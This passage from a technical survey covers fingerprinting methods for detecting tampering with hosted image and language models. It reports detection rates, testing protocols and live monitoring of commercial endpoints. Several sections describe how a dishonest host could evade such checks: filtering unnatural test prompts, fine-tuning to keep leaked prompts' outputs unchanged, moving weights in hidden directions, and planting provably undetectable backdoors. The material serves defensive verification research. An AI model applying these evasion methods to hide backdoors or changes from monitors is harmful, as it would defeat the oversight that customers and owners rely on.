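| Sensitive samples, adapted | 15.4% | 13.1% | 12.1% |
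| PublicCheck, adapted | 11.1% | 14.2% | 12.1% |

The first four rows are the most informative because they isolate the effect of the prompts. Optimised prompts roughly tripled or quadrupled the detection rate, and both parts of the objective helped. The comparison with the two image methods is less meaningful because those methods were designed for models that give one fixed label per input. The researchers adapted them by treating the most likely token as the label, but sampling often changes that label even in an intact model.

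Checking more tokens of each answer also improves detection. Hu and colleagues optimised a prompt so that the second and third tokens of its answer were sensitive as well as the first, which raised the LoRA detection rate from 42.3% to 68.9%. Each extra token requires another full round of optimisation.

### Low entropy or a tie

IBSF maximises entropy, while RESF minimises it. B3IT's border inputs resemble IBSF's images. The methods treat entropy differently because of how the model produces its answer and how large a change is expected.

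An image classifier returns its top label without sampling. When the top labels are nearly tied, an unchanged model still returns the same label but a slightly changed model may not, so high entropy doesn't cause false alarms. When a language model samples at an ordinary temperature, a near tie makes even the unchanged model return different tokens from one request to the next, so the checker needs many answers to detect a shift.

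In the earlier example, detecting a 0.1 drop in the first token's logit took about 25 times as many answers when that token had a probability of 99% as when two tokens were evenly split. If tampering lowers the logit by 10 instead, the 99% prompt works better. One answer is enough to detect the change, because the first token's probability falls below 1%. The evenly split prompt needs five answers, because the checker has to rule out that a run of identical tokens occurred by chance.

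Low-entropy prompts therefore work better when the checker can collect only a few answers, does not control the temperature, and expects tampering that changes the top prediction. RESF's search can also find prompts whose logits are unusually sensitive to the weights, which offsets part of low-entropy prompts' disadvantage for small changes. The 99% prompt needs a logit gap whose gradient is about five times as long to match the trace of F for an evenly split prompt.

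Ties are better for detecting small changes when the checker can set the temperature close to zero. Low-entropy prompts lose their sensitivity at such temperatures, as expected from the phase transition described earlier. Hu and colleagues saw signs of this when the host lowered the temperature to 0.1. RESF's detection rates fell, and the lowest rate with five prompts was about 85%.

Chauvin and colleagues point out that methods such as ESF need the original weights, so they work only on known models, while a customer can look for ties through the service itself. An owner with the weights could use both kinds of prompt, since low-entropy prompts would detect large changes quickly and ties would detect small changes that those prompts miss.

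### The cost of natural wording

Optimised prompts look very different from ordinary text. A common measure of this difference is perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts the text less well. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is on average as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. Short passages from Alpaca have a perplexity of about 20, while RESF's 20-token prompts average 5,729 and ESF's average about 5.6 million.

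A dishonest host could detect such prompts and send them to the original model, while sending all other requests to the tampered one. Bai and colleagues reply that most cloud services check outputs for harmful or private content but don't check whether inputs are natural. That may be true of hosts that aren't expecting a test, but a host that is expecting one could easily build a perplexity filter.

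Making the prompts natural lowers the detection rate. When Bai and colleagues added a term that kept each prompt close in meaning to its source text, the average perplexity fell to 66, but the detection rate was only 27.6% with one prompt and 93.4% with five. These rates are well below the lowest in ESF's main results, 43.4% and 99.2%.

Both teams also tried hiding the optimised tokens in longer text. RESF splits its 20 tokens into four groups and spreads them through 100 tokens of ordinary instructions, which lowers the average perplexity to 32. Hu and colleagues say that these prompts remain robust but give no detection rates. If the ordinary text has a perplexity of about 22, the optimised tokens must still have one of about 230, so a host that measured perplexity over a few tokens at a time could find them, even though the prompt as a whole would pass.

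## Tampering the fingerprint was not built for, and how to test for it

ESF and RESF detected nearly all the tampered models in their tests, but the researchers chose which kinds of tampering to include. A host may modify a model in a way that no test covered. How well a published detection rate applies to that modification depends on how much it differs from the ones the designers worked with.

### Four grades of unseen tampering

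Designers can use tampered models to create the prompts, to choose settings such as the number of prompts, or to set the alarm threshold. Suppose they have used models fine-tuned for 500 steps and models rounded to 4 bits. Later changes can be new in four ways:

| Grade | Example | What a detection shows |
|---|---|---|
| New instance | 500 steps of fine-tuning on different examples | The fingerprint doesn't depend on the particular models used |
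| New strength | Five steps of fine-tuning, or rounding to 8 bits | It works outside the range the designers used |
| New kind | Pruning, or an altered system prompt | It reacts to something that different kinds have in common |
| Informed change | Fine-tuning by someone who knows how the designers made the prompts | It works against a host who is trying to avoid detection |

These grades are not strictly in order of difficulty. Pruning half of a model's weights is a new kind of change that many tests would detect, while five steps of fine-tuning differ from 500 only in strength and are much harder to detect. A detection rate for a new kind of change is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how strong the change was. Informed changes raise a separate problem, because a host who knows the method can often recognise the test inputs, as Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026) found for image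 classifiers in *The Fingerprinting Paradox*.

### Where published tests fall on this scale

Known attacks can influence a fingerprint's design even if its designers never use a tampered model to build it. He and colleagues reported that their sensitive samples detected more than 99.95% of the attacks they tested. They generated these images using only the original network, but when measuring sensitivity they considered only the last layer's weights because of the attacks they knew about. An attack that leaves the last layer unchanged would be a much harder test of the method than another Trojan.

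Bai and colleagues write in their IBSF paper that a good fingerprint must detect kinds of tampering that were unknown when it was made. They tested IBSF on backdoors, Trojans, flipped bits, poisoning that lowers accuracy, attacks on single pictures, and compression, none of which were used to make the fingerprint images. But anyone who uses these results to choose how many classes meet at each image has used all six kinds of tampering to design the fingerprint. The same applies to B3IT's five prompts and three samples, which its designers chose after seeing results on the TinyChange benchmark.

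Thresholds can leak information in the same way. Suppose the unchanged model never scores above 2 and fine-tuned versions score between 8 and 10. A threshold of 5 separates the two groups, but it would miss a new kind of tampering that scores 4. A threshold just above 2, based on the unchanged model alone, would catch it. Permutation tests and RESF's rules don't use tampered models to set thresholds. An equal error rate, such as the 7.3% that Bruckner reported for one-word answers, requires choosing the threshold using scores from both groups. An AUC is calculated without choosing a threshold, so a high AUC doesn't show that a threshold fixed in advance would work on a new kind of tampering.

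Some kinds of tampering also overlap more than their names suggest. In the ESF and RESF experiments, most of the training data for a backdoor was ordinary fine-tuning data, and a single RESF prompt detected fully trained backdoors about as often as it detected full fine-tuning. The prompts probably detected the ordinary fine-tuning in both cases. A backdoor inserted by editing a few weights directly would better test whether the fingerprint can detect backdoors.

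### MiSentry: training images on modified models

Methods that use only the original model have to assume something about the direction of tampering. For IBSF, Bai and colleagues considered drawing many weight changes from the distribution they wanted to detect and searching for inputs that are highly sensitive to them on average. They called this approach general but hard to carry out, and instead assumed that all directions were equally likely.

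All five of IBSF's authors later worked on a method that does use modified models. They and three others presented it, under the name MiSentry, in He, Bai and colleagues (2024), *Towards Stricter Black-box Integrity Verification of Deep Neural Network Models*. According to Hoque and colleagues, MiSentry searches for images on which the original's predictions diverge as much as possible from those of a collection of modified models. It also keeps the entropy of the original's prediction within the range found for genuine images. An objective of this type has the general form

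$$\max_x\ \frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}D\big(f(x)\,\|\,f_m(x)\big)\qquad\text{with}\qquad H_{\min}\le H(f(x))\le H_{\max}$$

where f(x) is the original's output distribution for image x, f_m(x) is that of the m-th modified model, D is a divergence and H is the entropy. The limits on entropy make the images harder for a host to recognise, but they can also keep the search away from points where many classes tie.

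CGCL-codes' *BIV Benchmark*, the code that accompanies the paper, can produce 16 kinds of tampering, enough to build a fingerprint with some kinds and test it on others. They include fine-tuning or retraining some or all layers, distillation (training a new network to copy the original), quantization, pruning, several poisoning attacks, and "unlearning" of selected training data. The instructions cover how to create each kind but not which ones to keep for testing.

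### Five methods against six kinds of tampering

Hoque and colleagues compared MiSentry with four methods that use only the original model. They combined three types of image classifier with three datasets. For each of the nine combinations, they made five models with each of six kinds of modification. The table shows how often a single image's label changed, averaged over the combinations.

| Tampering | Ordinary photos | Sensitive samples | PublicCheck | MiSentry | IBSF | SDBF |
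|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer fine-tuning | 0.2% | 0.01% | 2.5% | 0.5% | 15.5% | 21.4% |
| Attack on one picture | 0.9% | 18.9% | 5.6% | 4.5% | 13.2% | 19.0% |
| Backdoor | 6.4% | 30.6% | 49.8% | 38.7% | 76.3% | 79.4% |
| Up to five flipped bits | 2.3% | 0.03% | 25.7% | 10.0% | 47.2% | 48.0% |
| Quantization (4 to 8 bits) | 21.1% | 18.8% | 51.7% | 43.0% | 61.0% | 66.4% |
| Pruning (5% to 40%) | 11.6% | 9.7% | 40.8% | 28.1% | 61.4% | 62.0% |
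| Average | 7.1% | 13.0% | 29.4% | 20.8% | 45.8% | 49.4% |

MiSentry's images changed label two to six times as often as ordinary photographs for all six kinds of modification. IBSF and SDBF did better still on all six, without using any modified models. This doesn't settle whether training on modified models is worthwhile, because entropy limits that IBSF and SDBF don't have also lower MiSentry's performance. Hoque and colleagues wrote their own versions of MiSentry and SDBF, so the original programs might perform differently. They trained MiSentry on 12 modified models per combination but do not list the kinds of modification, so these figures don't show how well it detects a kind it wasn't trained on.

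How well sensitive samples perform depends heavily on the kind of tampering. They would have ranked above IBSF in a study that included only attacks on single pictures, but they did worse than ordinary photographs on four of the six kinds tested, including fine-tuning of the last layer, the one layer they were designed for. This fine-tuning was extremely light, stopping as soon as it changed one prediction on a set of probe images, or after 5,000 steps. The method's near-perfect results in 2019 evidently did not carry over to such light fine-tuning. One likely reason is that sensitive samples have large gradients but are not guaranteed to be near a decision boundary, so a small change to the model rarely flips the label. The new study also limited how far sensitive samples could differ from the original photographs, which may have weakened them further.

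Averages hide most of this variation. If each SDBF image were an independent trial at the average detection rate of 49.4%, five images would detect tampering at least 95% of the time. At SDBF's lowest rate, 19.0%, the same reliability would take 15 images. MiSentry would need 13 images at its average rate and about 600 at its lowest. The true numbers are probably higher, because when one image misses a tampered model, the others are more likely to miss it too.

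### When training on modified models should carry over

The expansion for small changes helps explain when a trained fingerprint would react to something new. If the m-th model in the collection differs from the original by a weight change Dₘ, the average divergence is close to a constant times

$$\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}D_m^{\top}F\,D_m$$

where F is the Fisher information matrix for the input. RESF's trace weights all directions equally, while this average counts only directions that the collection contains. Twelve models contain at most 12 independent directions, and a network can have millions or billions of weights. Training on modified models can therefore be better than the trace for familiar tampering and much worse for unfamiliar tampering.

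Suppose a model has two weights and there are three candidate prompts:

| Prompt | Gradient | Output shift if the first weight rises by 0.1 | Output shift if the second weight rises by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 0) | 0.30 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 2) | 0 | 0.20 |
| 3 | (2, 1.5) | 0.20 | 0.15 |

If every model in the collection changes only the first weight, training selects prompt 1, which can't detect a change to the second. If equally many models that change the second weight are added, training that maximises the average squared shift still selects prompt 1, because the averages for prompts 1, 2 and 3 are 0.045, 0.020 and 0.031. Training that maximises the smallest shift selects prompt 3, which reacts to both changes. Prompts 1 and 2 together would also cover both, but training would find that pair only if it scored prompts in pairs rather than individually.

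Prompts trained to detect one kind of tampering are most likely to detect another when both change the weights in similar directions. Chauvin and colleagues suggest treating a LoRA update as an approximation, restricted to fewer dimensions, of the update that full fine-tuning would make on the same data. If so, prompts trained on full fine-tuning should also detect LoRA, provided the LoRA change is large enough. There is less reason to expect them to detect quantization, because rounding errors don't depend on training data.

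Training can also select prompts that only appear to work. Suppose each of 10,000 candidate prompts has an even chance of reacting to any given modified model, independently of the others. Each prompt then has a 1 in 4,096 chance of reacting to all 12 models in a collection, so two or three prompts would get a perfect score by luck. On six fresh models, each of these would have only a 1 in 64 chance of another perfect score. Testing on fresh models of the same kinds is enough to expose this problem, but it can't show whether the prompts depend on something all the models share, such as a single fine-tuning dataset.

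None of the language-model methods described here trains its prompts on a collection of modified models. IRIS comes closest, since it trains a classifier to distinguish the original's answers from those of a particular substitute, but it does not optimise the prompts. Memory is one obstacle. An 8-billion-weight model takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so the original and 12 full copies would need 208 gigabytes for their weights alone. LoRA versions need far less, because they share the original's weights. A simpler approach would be to run each model separately on a large pool of prompts and keep a small set that detects as many kinds of tampering as possible. This requires only the models' outputs, not gradients, but the problem of lucky prompts becomes worse as the pool grows.

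### MetaFinger: the same training for the opposite purpose

Yang, Wang and Wang, in *MetaFinger*, trained images on model variants to make an ownership fingerprint. They wanted copies of a stolen classifier to keep giving the same label after modification, and unrelated classifiers to give a different one. Their method works as follows:

1. Make a positive group by adding random noise to the protected model's weights and fine-tuning it to recover its accuracy. Make a negative group from models trained independently, with noisy and fine-tuned variants of each.
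2. Set some models from both groups aside for validation.
3. Adjust the images to reduce

$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{KL}(a\,\|\,p_i)-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{KL}(a\,\|\,n_i)$$

where a is the output of one positive model, pᵢ and nᵢ are the outputs of randomly chosen positive and negative models, and λ sets how much the negative models count.

4. Keep an image only if every positive validation model gives it the same label and no negative validation model does.

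An integrity fingerprint would need the opposite sign on the first term, because it has to react to modified copies of the original.

MetaFinger was tested on some changes that its training did not include. The positive models in training were all noisy, fine-tuned copies, but more than 95% of the images kept their label after Yang and colleagues pruned up to 70% of the weights and fine-tuned the model again. This change was only partly new, since training also included fine-tuning. The negative models in training were all ResNets, a common type of image network. Unrelated models should rarely give the expected label, and unrelated ResNets gave it for 4.0% of the images. Two other network types did about as well, at 4.0% and 4.7%, but InceptionV3 gave it for 12.3%, about three times the rate for ResNets.

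Variety in the collection also mattered. Without noisy variants, even 15 independently trained negative models did not give good results. With six models and five variants of each, the gap in matching labels between positive and negative models reached 93 percentage points. A designer of integrity fingerprints might also be able to train fewer models by using noisy variants, though these represent only some of the ways a host can change a model.

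MetaFinger's success on new changes doesn't mean that an integrity fingerprint would generalise as well. An image far from any decision boundary keeps its label under a small enough weight change in any direction, but an image close to a boundary changes label only if the weights move in a direction that pushes it across. Even if two classes are tied, about half of random changes leave the original label in place. Distance from the boundary can therefore make a single image resistant to unknown changes, but detecting such changes usually requires several inputs that respond to different directions.

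### A protocol for unseen tampering

A fair test has to keep whole families of tampering out of the design, and not just individual models. The following protocol would do this for a language model:

1. Sort the modifications into families by how they change the model, and treat close relatives as one family. Full fine-tuning, LoRA and backdoors inserted by fine-tuning belong together. Quantization, pruning, replacement and altered system prompts are separate families.
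2. Leave out one family. Use the others to create the prompts, choose every setting and decide how to combine answers from different prompts.
3. Set the alarm threshold from the unchanged model and a set of harmless changes, and record it before testing anything from the family left out.
4. Test that family at a range of strengths, from barely changed to badly damaged.
5. Test harmless changes that played no part in step 3, and record the false alarms.
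6. Send the same number of ordinary prompts to the same models, for comparison.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 with each family left out in turn, and report the worst result next to the average.

A method that uses no tampered models to create its prompts can skip that part of step 2, but its designers still have to choose its settings. If they revise the method after seeing the results of step 7, the families left out are no longer unseen, and the designers need a new family for the final test.

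Comparing different kinds of tampering requires a measure of strength that applies to all of them. The number of training steps is a poor measure. Chauvin and colleagues found that 256 steps of LoRA moved a small Qwen model's weights by 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, almost the same distance as a single step of full fine-tuning. Comparing the two methods at 256 steps each would confuse the difference between them with a 250-fold difference in the size of the change. The distance the weights move is a better measure, but it doesn't apply to an altered system prompt, and changes of equal distance can have very different effects on the outputs. A checker could also measure the average KL divergence on ordinary prompts, which shows how much users' answers would change. A dangerous backdoor would still score low on this measure, so for backdoors the checker would also need to measure how often the trigger works.

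How easily fine-tuning can be detected also depends on the content of the training data. For TinyChange, Chauvin and colleagues fine-tuned their models on real users' conversations with GPT-4. They expected this change to be hard to detect because the data resembles what the models already produce. Fine-tuning on medical records or a new language could be much easier to detect after the same number of steps.

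The harmless changes should include different chips, levels of traffic and versions of the serving software. When Leshin and colleagues switched serving software but kept the same weights, their monitor raised an alarm at the first check. If the owner considers such a switch acceptable, the threshold has to be high enough not to flag it, and the detection rates should be measured at that higher threshold.

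The comparison with ordinary prompts in step 6 guards against crediting a fingerprint for detecting easy cases. In Hoque and colleagues' experiments, sensitive samples changed label for 18.8% of quantized models, compared with 21.1% for ordinary photographs.

Testers should also look for kinds of tampering that a method's design makes it likely to miss. Chauvin and colleagues give an example for their own method, which reads only the first token of each answer. A provider could save money at busy times by making the model more likely to end its answers early, without changing the first token's probabilities. TinyChange includes no such change.

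### How many models and families a test needs

Suppose a fingerprint misses tampered models at an unknown rate p, and a test on n independent models produces no misses. The chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting it to 5% gives the highest miss rate that the test leaves open at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

| Models tested, all detected | Highest miss rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
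| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

A fingerprint that detects 10 out of 10 tampered models could still miss a quarter of all tampered models. In a test of 30, a single miss raises the upper limit on the miss rate from 9.5% to 14.9%.

These limits apply to new models drawn from the same source as the tested ones. For new kinds of tampering, the limit depends on the number of families tested. A fingerprint that detects all six families in a test could still miss up to 39% of new families, even if the six were a random sample of all possible kinds. Researchers instead test the kinds they know about and can produce, so the true share of missed kinds could be higher, and no calculation based on the six can rule this out.

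Testing more models per family helps less than it seems to. Five models from each of six families make 30 models, but models from one family tend to be detected or missed together. If the correlation between their outcomes is ρ, the 30 models are worth roughly

$$\frac{30}{1+4\rho}$$

independent ones. With no correlation the limit is 9.5%. At a correlation of 0.5, the 30 models are worth 10 and the limit is 26%. If families are always detected or missed as a whole, the 30 are worth six and the limit returns to 39%.

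Repeated tests on one tampered model add even less. The TinyChange studies ran 1,000 tests on each version, which measures the detection rate for that version precisely. But the benchmark contains only five kinds of modification. A method that detected all five perfectly could still miss up to 45% of new kinds, again assuming the kinds were a random sample. Reducing that limit to 10% would take 29 kinds.

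The lowest detection rate among the families is reliable only if the tester tries enough models in each one. Suppose a fingerprint truly detects 90% of models in each of six families, and a tester tries ten models per family. There is an 84% chance that the measured rate will be 80% or lower in at least one family, and a 35% chance that it will be 70% or lower in at least one. A tester who reports only the lowest rate could mistake bad luck for a real weakness, so each family's rate should come with its own margin of error.

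The same formula applies to false alarms. A test that raises none on 30 servers running unchanged models could still have a false-alarm rate of 9.5%. To show with 95% confidence that an hourly check raises at most one false alarm a year on average, the tester would need about 26,000 independent checks of unchanged models with no alarms.

### Live services as a test on unknown changes

Monitoring commercial services avoids the problem of researchers choosing the tampering, because the providers decide what to change. The two long monitoring studies by Chauvin and colleagues, described earlier, come closest to a test on unknown changes. Logprob tracking flagged 37 changes on 189 endpoints, and B3IT flagged eight on 53 endpoints in 23 days.

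Chauvin and colleagues set a very high threshold for logprob tracking. Every hour, they compared the latest 24 responses with the previous 24. They flagged a change only if the average gap between logprobs was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's own recent average. This rule prevents ordinary fluctuations from causing alarms, but it also misses some large changes. If a provider restored the original model after two hours, only two of the 24 responses would come from the changed model, and they would have to shift the logprobs by an average of 12 to reach the 1.0 threshold. A provider who spread a shift of 1.5 evenly over 30 days would move the average by only 0.05 per day.

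The researchers followed the endpoints for a combined 42.8 years and flagged 37 changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. The rate varied widely between providers, with 2.2 at Fireworks, 0.8 at Chutes, and no flags at OpenAI in 6.9 endpoint-years. The true rate of changes large enough to be flagged at OpenAI could still be as high as 0.43 per endpoint per year. Two of the 37 flags were on free endpoints and also appeared on the paid versions, so they probably do not represent separate events.

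Asked about the flags, Lambda and Nebius replied that they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Fireworks and xAI did not reply. At Chutes, the tokens returned for a small Llama model changed while their probabilities stayed the same. Chauvin and colleagues think the cause was probably a superficial change to the tokenizer, the component that converts text into tokens and back. If so, the test correctly detected a change in the outputs, but the model's weights had not changed.

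For B3IT, Chauvin and colleagues sampled each endpoint once a day and flagged a change if the average total variation distance (TV) from the reference stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four. With five evenly split prompts, chance alone pushes the average above 0.5 about once in 1,000 checks, so four such days in a row are extremely unlikely unless something has changed. But the rule could not detect changes in the first or last four days of the 23-day study, leaving about 15 days in which it could.

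A public changelog confirms only one of the flags, Together AI's redirection of Mistral 7B on 29 January. Two more flags concerned DeepSeek-V3-0324, as hosted by Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together had announced on 23 January that it was redirecting that model to DeepSeek-V3.1, and Chauvin and colleagues suggest that the other two hosts may have made a similar switch. That is plausible, but one company's announcement is weak evidence of what the other two did.

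Eight flags in 23 days on 53 endpoints come to about 2.4 per endpoint per year, almost three times the rate for logprob tracking. B3IT might be more sensitive than logprob tracking, which used a very high threshold for flagging changes. It might also raise more false alarms, or the endpoints in the second study might have changed more often. The two studies covered different endpoints at different times, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right.

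Neither study can provide a detection rate, because nobody knows how many changes the providers made. The share of flags that were tampering is also unknown. Only one flag out of eight was confirmed, but the other seven could also be correct, since most providers publish no record of their changes. A confirmed redirection to a model twice the size is an easy case, so it gives little information about detecting light fine-tuning or backdoors.

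A tester could recover some of the missing information. Logprob tracking flagged 37 changes, 34 of them on models with public weights. A tester could run those weights and check whether the endpoint's outputs had moved towards or away from what those weights produce. A tester could also list every change announced in the changelogs and count how many the monitor flagged. This would measure the detection rate for announced changes, which are probably larger than unannounced ones.

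Running two methods on the same endpoints would give a rough estimate of how many changes both had missed. Suppose one method flags 20 changes, the other flags 16, and eight appear on both lists. The second method found 40% of the changes on the first list. If it also found 40% of all changes, there were 40 in total, and both methods missed 12. Ecologists use the same calculation to count animals. It assumes that the methods miss changes independently, but both logprob tracking and B3IT react most to large changes, so the number missed would probably be higher than the estimate. False alarms would push the estimate up and could hide this underestimate.

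A cooperative provider could supply the strongest evidence by making changes on dates it keeps secret from the tester. If it mixed real modifications with harmless changes, such as moving the model to new hardware, the tester could measure the detection rate and the false-alarm rate under real traffic.

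## Changes that a set of test prompts cannot reveal

Better tests could show how often a fingerprint misses the changes that providers actually make. But any fixed set of prompts would miss some changes. A host could move the weights in a direction that leaves the outputs on those prompts the same, or confine the effects of the change to inputs that the checker will never send.

### More weights than measurements

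Suppose a checker sends N prompts and learns the exact probability of every possible first token. With a vocabulary of V tokens, each prompt supplies V − 1 independent numbers, because the probabilities add up to one. A counting argument then rests on three premises:

1. The fingerprint's result depends only on these N(V − 1) probabilities, which vary smoothly with the weights.
2. The model has more than N(V − 1) weights.
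3. Users send at least one other prompt whose output has a gradient that is not a weighted sum of the test prompts' gradients.

Premises 1 and 2 imply that some weight changes leave every measured probability unchanged to first order, so DᵀFD is zero for every test prompt. Premise 3 implies that some of these changes affect users. Without premise 3, they might all be harmless, because doubling some weights and halving the weights they feed into can leave every answer unchanged.

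Qwen2.5-0.5B has 494 million weights and a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens. Its outputs on five prompts can therefore reflect at most 760,000 independent directions of weight change, or 0.15% of the total. With fewer than about 3,250 prompts, at least one direction is guaranteed to stay hidden from the checker. For Llama 3 8B, the threshold is about 63,000 prompts.

A host that leaves the last layer alone has even more freedom to change the model without affecting its outputs on the test prompts. Chauvin and colleagues explain in their analysis of the logits that the earlier weights affect the output only through the hidden vector that enters the last layer. In Qwen2.5-0.5B this vector has 896 entries, so keeping it fixed on five prompts puts only 4,480 conditions on the remaining 358 million weights.

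A change to a model's weights can alter its output on a user's prompt but not on the test prompt. Suppose a model has two weights, 2 and 1, and the gap between two tokens' logits on the test prompt is the product of the weights, 2. Changing the weights to 2.5 and 0.8 leaves the product at 2, so the output on the test prompt is exactly the same. If the gap on a user's prompt is the first weight minus the second, it rises from 1 to 1.7, and the leading token's probability rises from 73% to 85%.

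A straight step in a hidden direction usually has a small second-order effect on the model's answers to the test prompts. Halving such a step multiplies the number of answers needed to detect it by about 16, compared with four for an ordinary small change. A host can make a larger hidden change by taking many small steps and recomputing the hidden directions after each one.

### Aiming for a hidden direction

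The counting argument shows that hidden changes exist, but ordinary fine-tuning and compression aren't designed to produce them. The hidden directions form a subspace with fewer dimensions than the full space of weights, so a random change drawn from a continuous distribution over all the weights has zero probability of lying in it.

That reply is weaker than it sounds, because a change can affect the test prompts too little to be detected. If five prompts respond to 0.15% of directions, the part of a random change that lies in those directions has about 4% of the change's total length. Whether 4% is enough to detect depends on how sensitive the prompts are and how much the host's servers vary. The designers' tests of ESF and RESF are better evidence. Five prompts of either type detected over 96% of the fine-tuned and compressed models, none of which had been trained to avoid the prompts.

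A host that knows the test prompts can train the model to keep its responses to them unchanged. Bai and colleagues tested this by splitting a pool of ESF prompts in half and giving one half to a simulated attacker. The attacker fine-tuned the last three layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B while trying to keep the recorded tokens for the leaked prompts unchanged. As training went on, the detection rate with one leaked prompt fell to zero, while the rate with the secret prompts dropped only slightly. In one place the paper describes the training data as clean, and in another as containing a backdoor, so it is unclear which kind of tampering the attacker was hiding.

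The count helps explain why the attacker succeeded on the leaked half. ESF's standard pool has 500 prompts, so about 250 leaked. Fixing the hidden vector on all of them would mean meeting 224,000 conditions, and the last three layers have about 45 million weights. ESF requires even less than that, because it accepts any of the original's 50 most likely tokens.

Bai and colleagues credit the secret prompts' success to the variety of texts they used to build them. The result is also relevant to a host that has no leaked prompts but knows the method and generates its own. Both halves of the pool came from the same procedure, yet training against one half did little to defeat the other. However, a host could generate far more than 250 prompts, and the experiment covers only one small model.

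Keeping prompts secret is difficult because the host receives every one of them. Hoque and colleagues prove that test prompts can be statistically distinguished from ordinary ones to the extent that tampering changes their outputs more often. A cautious checker would therefore use each prompt only once, so a pool of 500 would last for 100 checks of five prompts each, or about four days of hourly monitoring.

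Replacing the prompts takes substantial computation. At ESF's speed for Qwen2.5-7B, making enough candidates to yield five new prompts would take about an hour, so using new prompts for every hourly check would keep ESF's two chips fully occupied.

### Changes that wait for a trigger

If a backdoored model behaves exactly like the original except when its input contains a secret trigger, the divergence is zero on every prompt without the trigger, and sending those prompts more often reveals nothing. Llama 3's vocabulary allows about 10⁵¹ sequences of ten tokens, so if the trigger is one of them, a billion random guesses would have about a 1 in 10⁴² chance of including it.

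Most backdoors in published tests are less well hidden, because the fine-tuning that installs them also changes the model's answers to other prompts. A checker can look for those changes, or search for the trigger with a better method than random guessing. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that neither approach can work for some backdoors.

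Their theorem concerns a malicious trainer who supplies a classifier with two possible labels. For any training procedure, the trainer can produce a backdoored classifier with these properties:

- Anyone with a secret key can slightly alter any input so that the classifier changes its label.
- No efficient test that only queries the classifier can distinguish it from an honestly trained one.
- Seeing examples of altered inputs does not help anyone without the key to make new ones.

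The proof assumes, as most of modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The proof also assumes that the trainer can build the classifier freely. A host that can change a model only by fine-tuning it on poisoned data has less freedom. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size, so the theorem doesn't rule out detection by exhaustive search, which would be impractically slow.

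*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows how much this restriction matters. If the trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels of its training examples, then training the model amounts to learning the rule. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could learn it by repeating the training. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

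Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's rose together. When the rule was as hard to learn as a standard cryptographic problem, neither did better than chance. The defender in these results has the model's weights and a supply of known triggers, but a black-box checker has neither. A rule that is easy to learn from examples can still be almost impossible to discover without them.

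### Does access to the weights help?

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a narrower result for testers who can read the weights. It covers two methods of training networks with one hidden layer, where the attacker tampers only with the random numbers used in training. No efficient test can distinguish the tampered network from an honestly trained one, provided that certain problems about lattices or about finding hidden structure in random data are computationally hard.

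Later work extends this to some language models and to certain deep networks, with restrictions in each case. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes the language model extension, from 2024, as far from practical and notes that even its models without a backdoor have to contain deliberately scrambled programs. The paper's own result covers deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input. Even testers with unlimited computing power have at most a small advantage over guessing whether such a network has a backdoor. Leaving out logarithmic factors, compressing 10,000 input values to 100 limits that advantage to about 0.1. The backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that the network treats as nearly identical, rather than change an input's label.

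These white-box results matter less for tampering by a host than for tampering by the original trainer. An owner who has the original weights can detect any backdoor added later by comparing the two files bit by bit, but it is hard to get access to the file the host is actually running.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Defenders can sometimes disable a backdoor that they cannot detect. One method in the 2022 paper runs the classifier on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and averages the outputs. This works if the noise is much larger than the change that activates the backdoor, but too much noise also ruins the answers to ordinary inputs. Further training is less dependable. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to convert any neural network into one of similar size that computes the same function and that gradient descent leaves unchanged.

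*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer et al., 2024) gives methods that provably weaken or remove some backdoors using only queries. The methods rely on known structure in the correct answers. For instance, if the correct answer is three times the input, a user who wants the answer for 7 can pick a random number r, ask about 7 + r and about r, and subtract the second answer from the first. Neither query on its own reveals the 7 or is likely to contain a trigger. Questions in ordinary language rarely have correct answers with structure this simple, so the approach does not directly apply to a chatbot.

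### What a cooperative host can add

A cooperative host can provide evidence about the computation behind the answers users receive. The checker then doesn't have to guess a trigger or choose prompts whose outputs would shift under any change to the model.

The evidence that takes the least computation is a hash of the weights, a short string computed in one pass over the file. In practice, changing even one bit of the file changes the hash, so it detects weight changes in every direction. But a published hash does not show that the host used that file to answer a request. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) makes the same objection to signed receipts, which come from the party whose honesty is in question.

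Attested hardware can link a model's answers to the file that produced them. A secure chip signs a statement about the code and data it has loaded, and the customer checks the signature. The statement has to cover the system prompt and the serving software as well as the weights, because answers can change while the weights stay the same, as in the Grok incident of May 2025. Customers still have to trust the chip maker's keys and firmware, and the chip's resistance to attacks that extract secrets from side effects such as timing. Song adds that the method works only on particular GPUs, not on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

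### TOPLOC: a record of the model's internal values

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the host keep a compact record of each computation. Every 32 tokens, the host saves the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden layer, packed into 258 bytes. A checker with the model's weights later runs the whole text through the model in one pass and compares the resulting values with the record. In tests with Llama-2-13B, making the record added 0.26 milliseconds per token, and checking it took 81 milliseconds.

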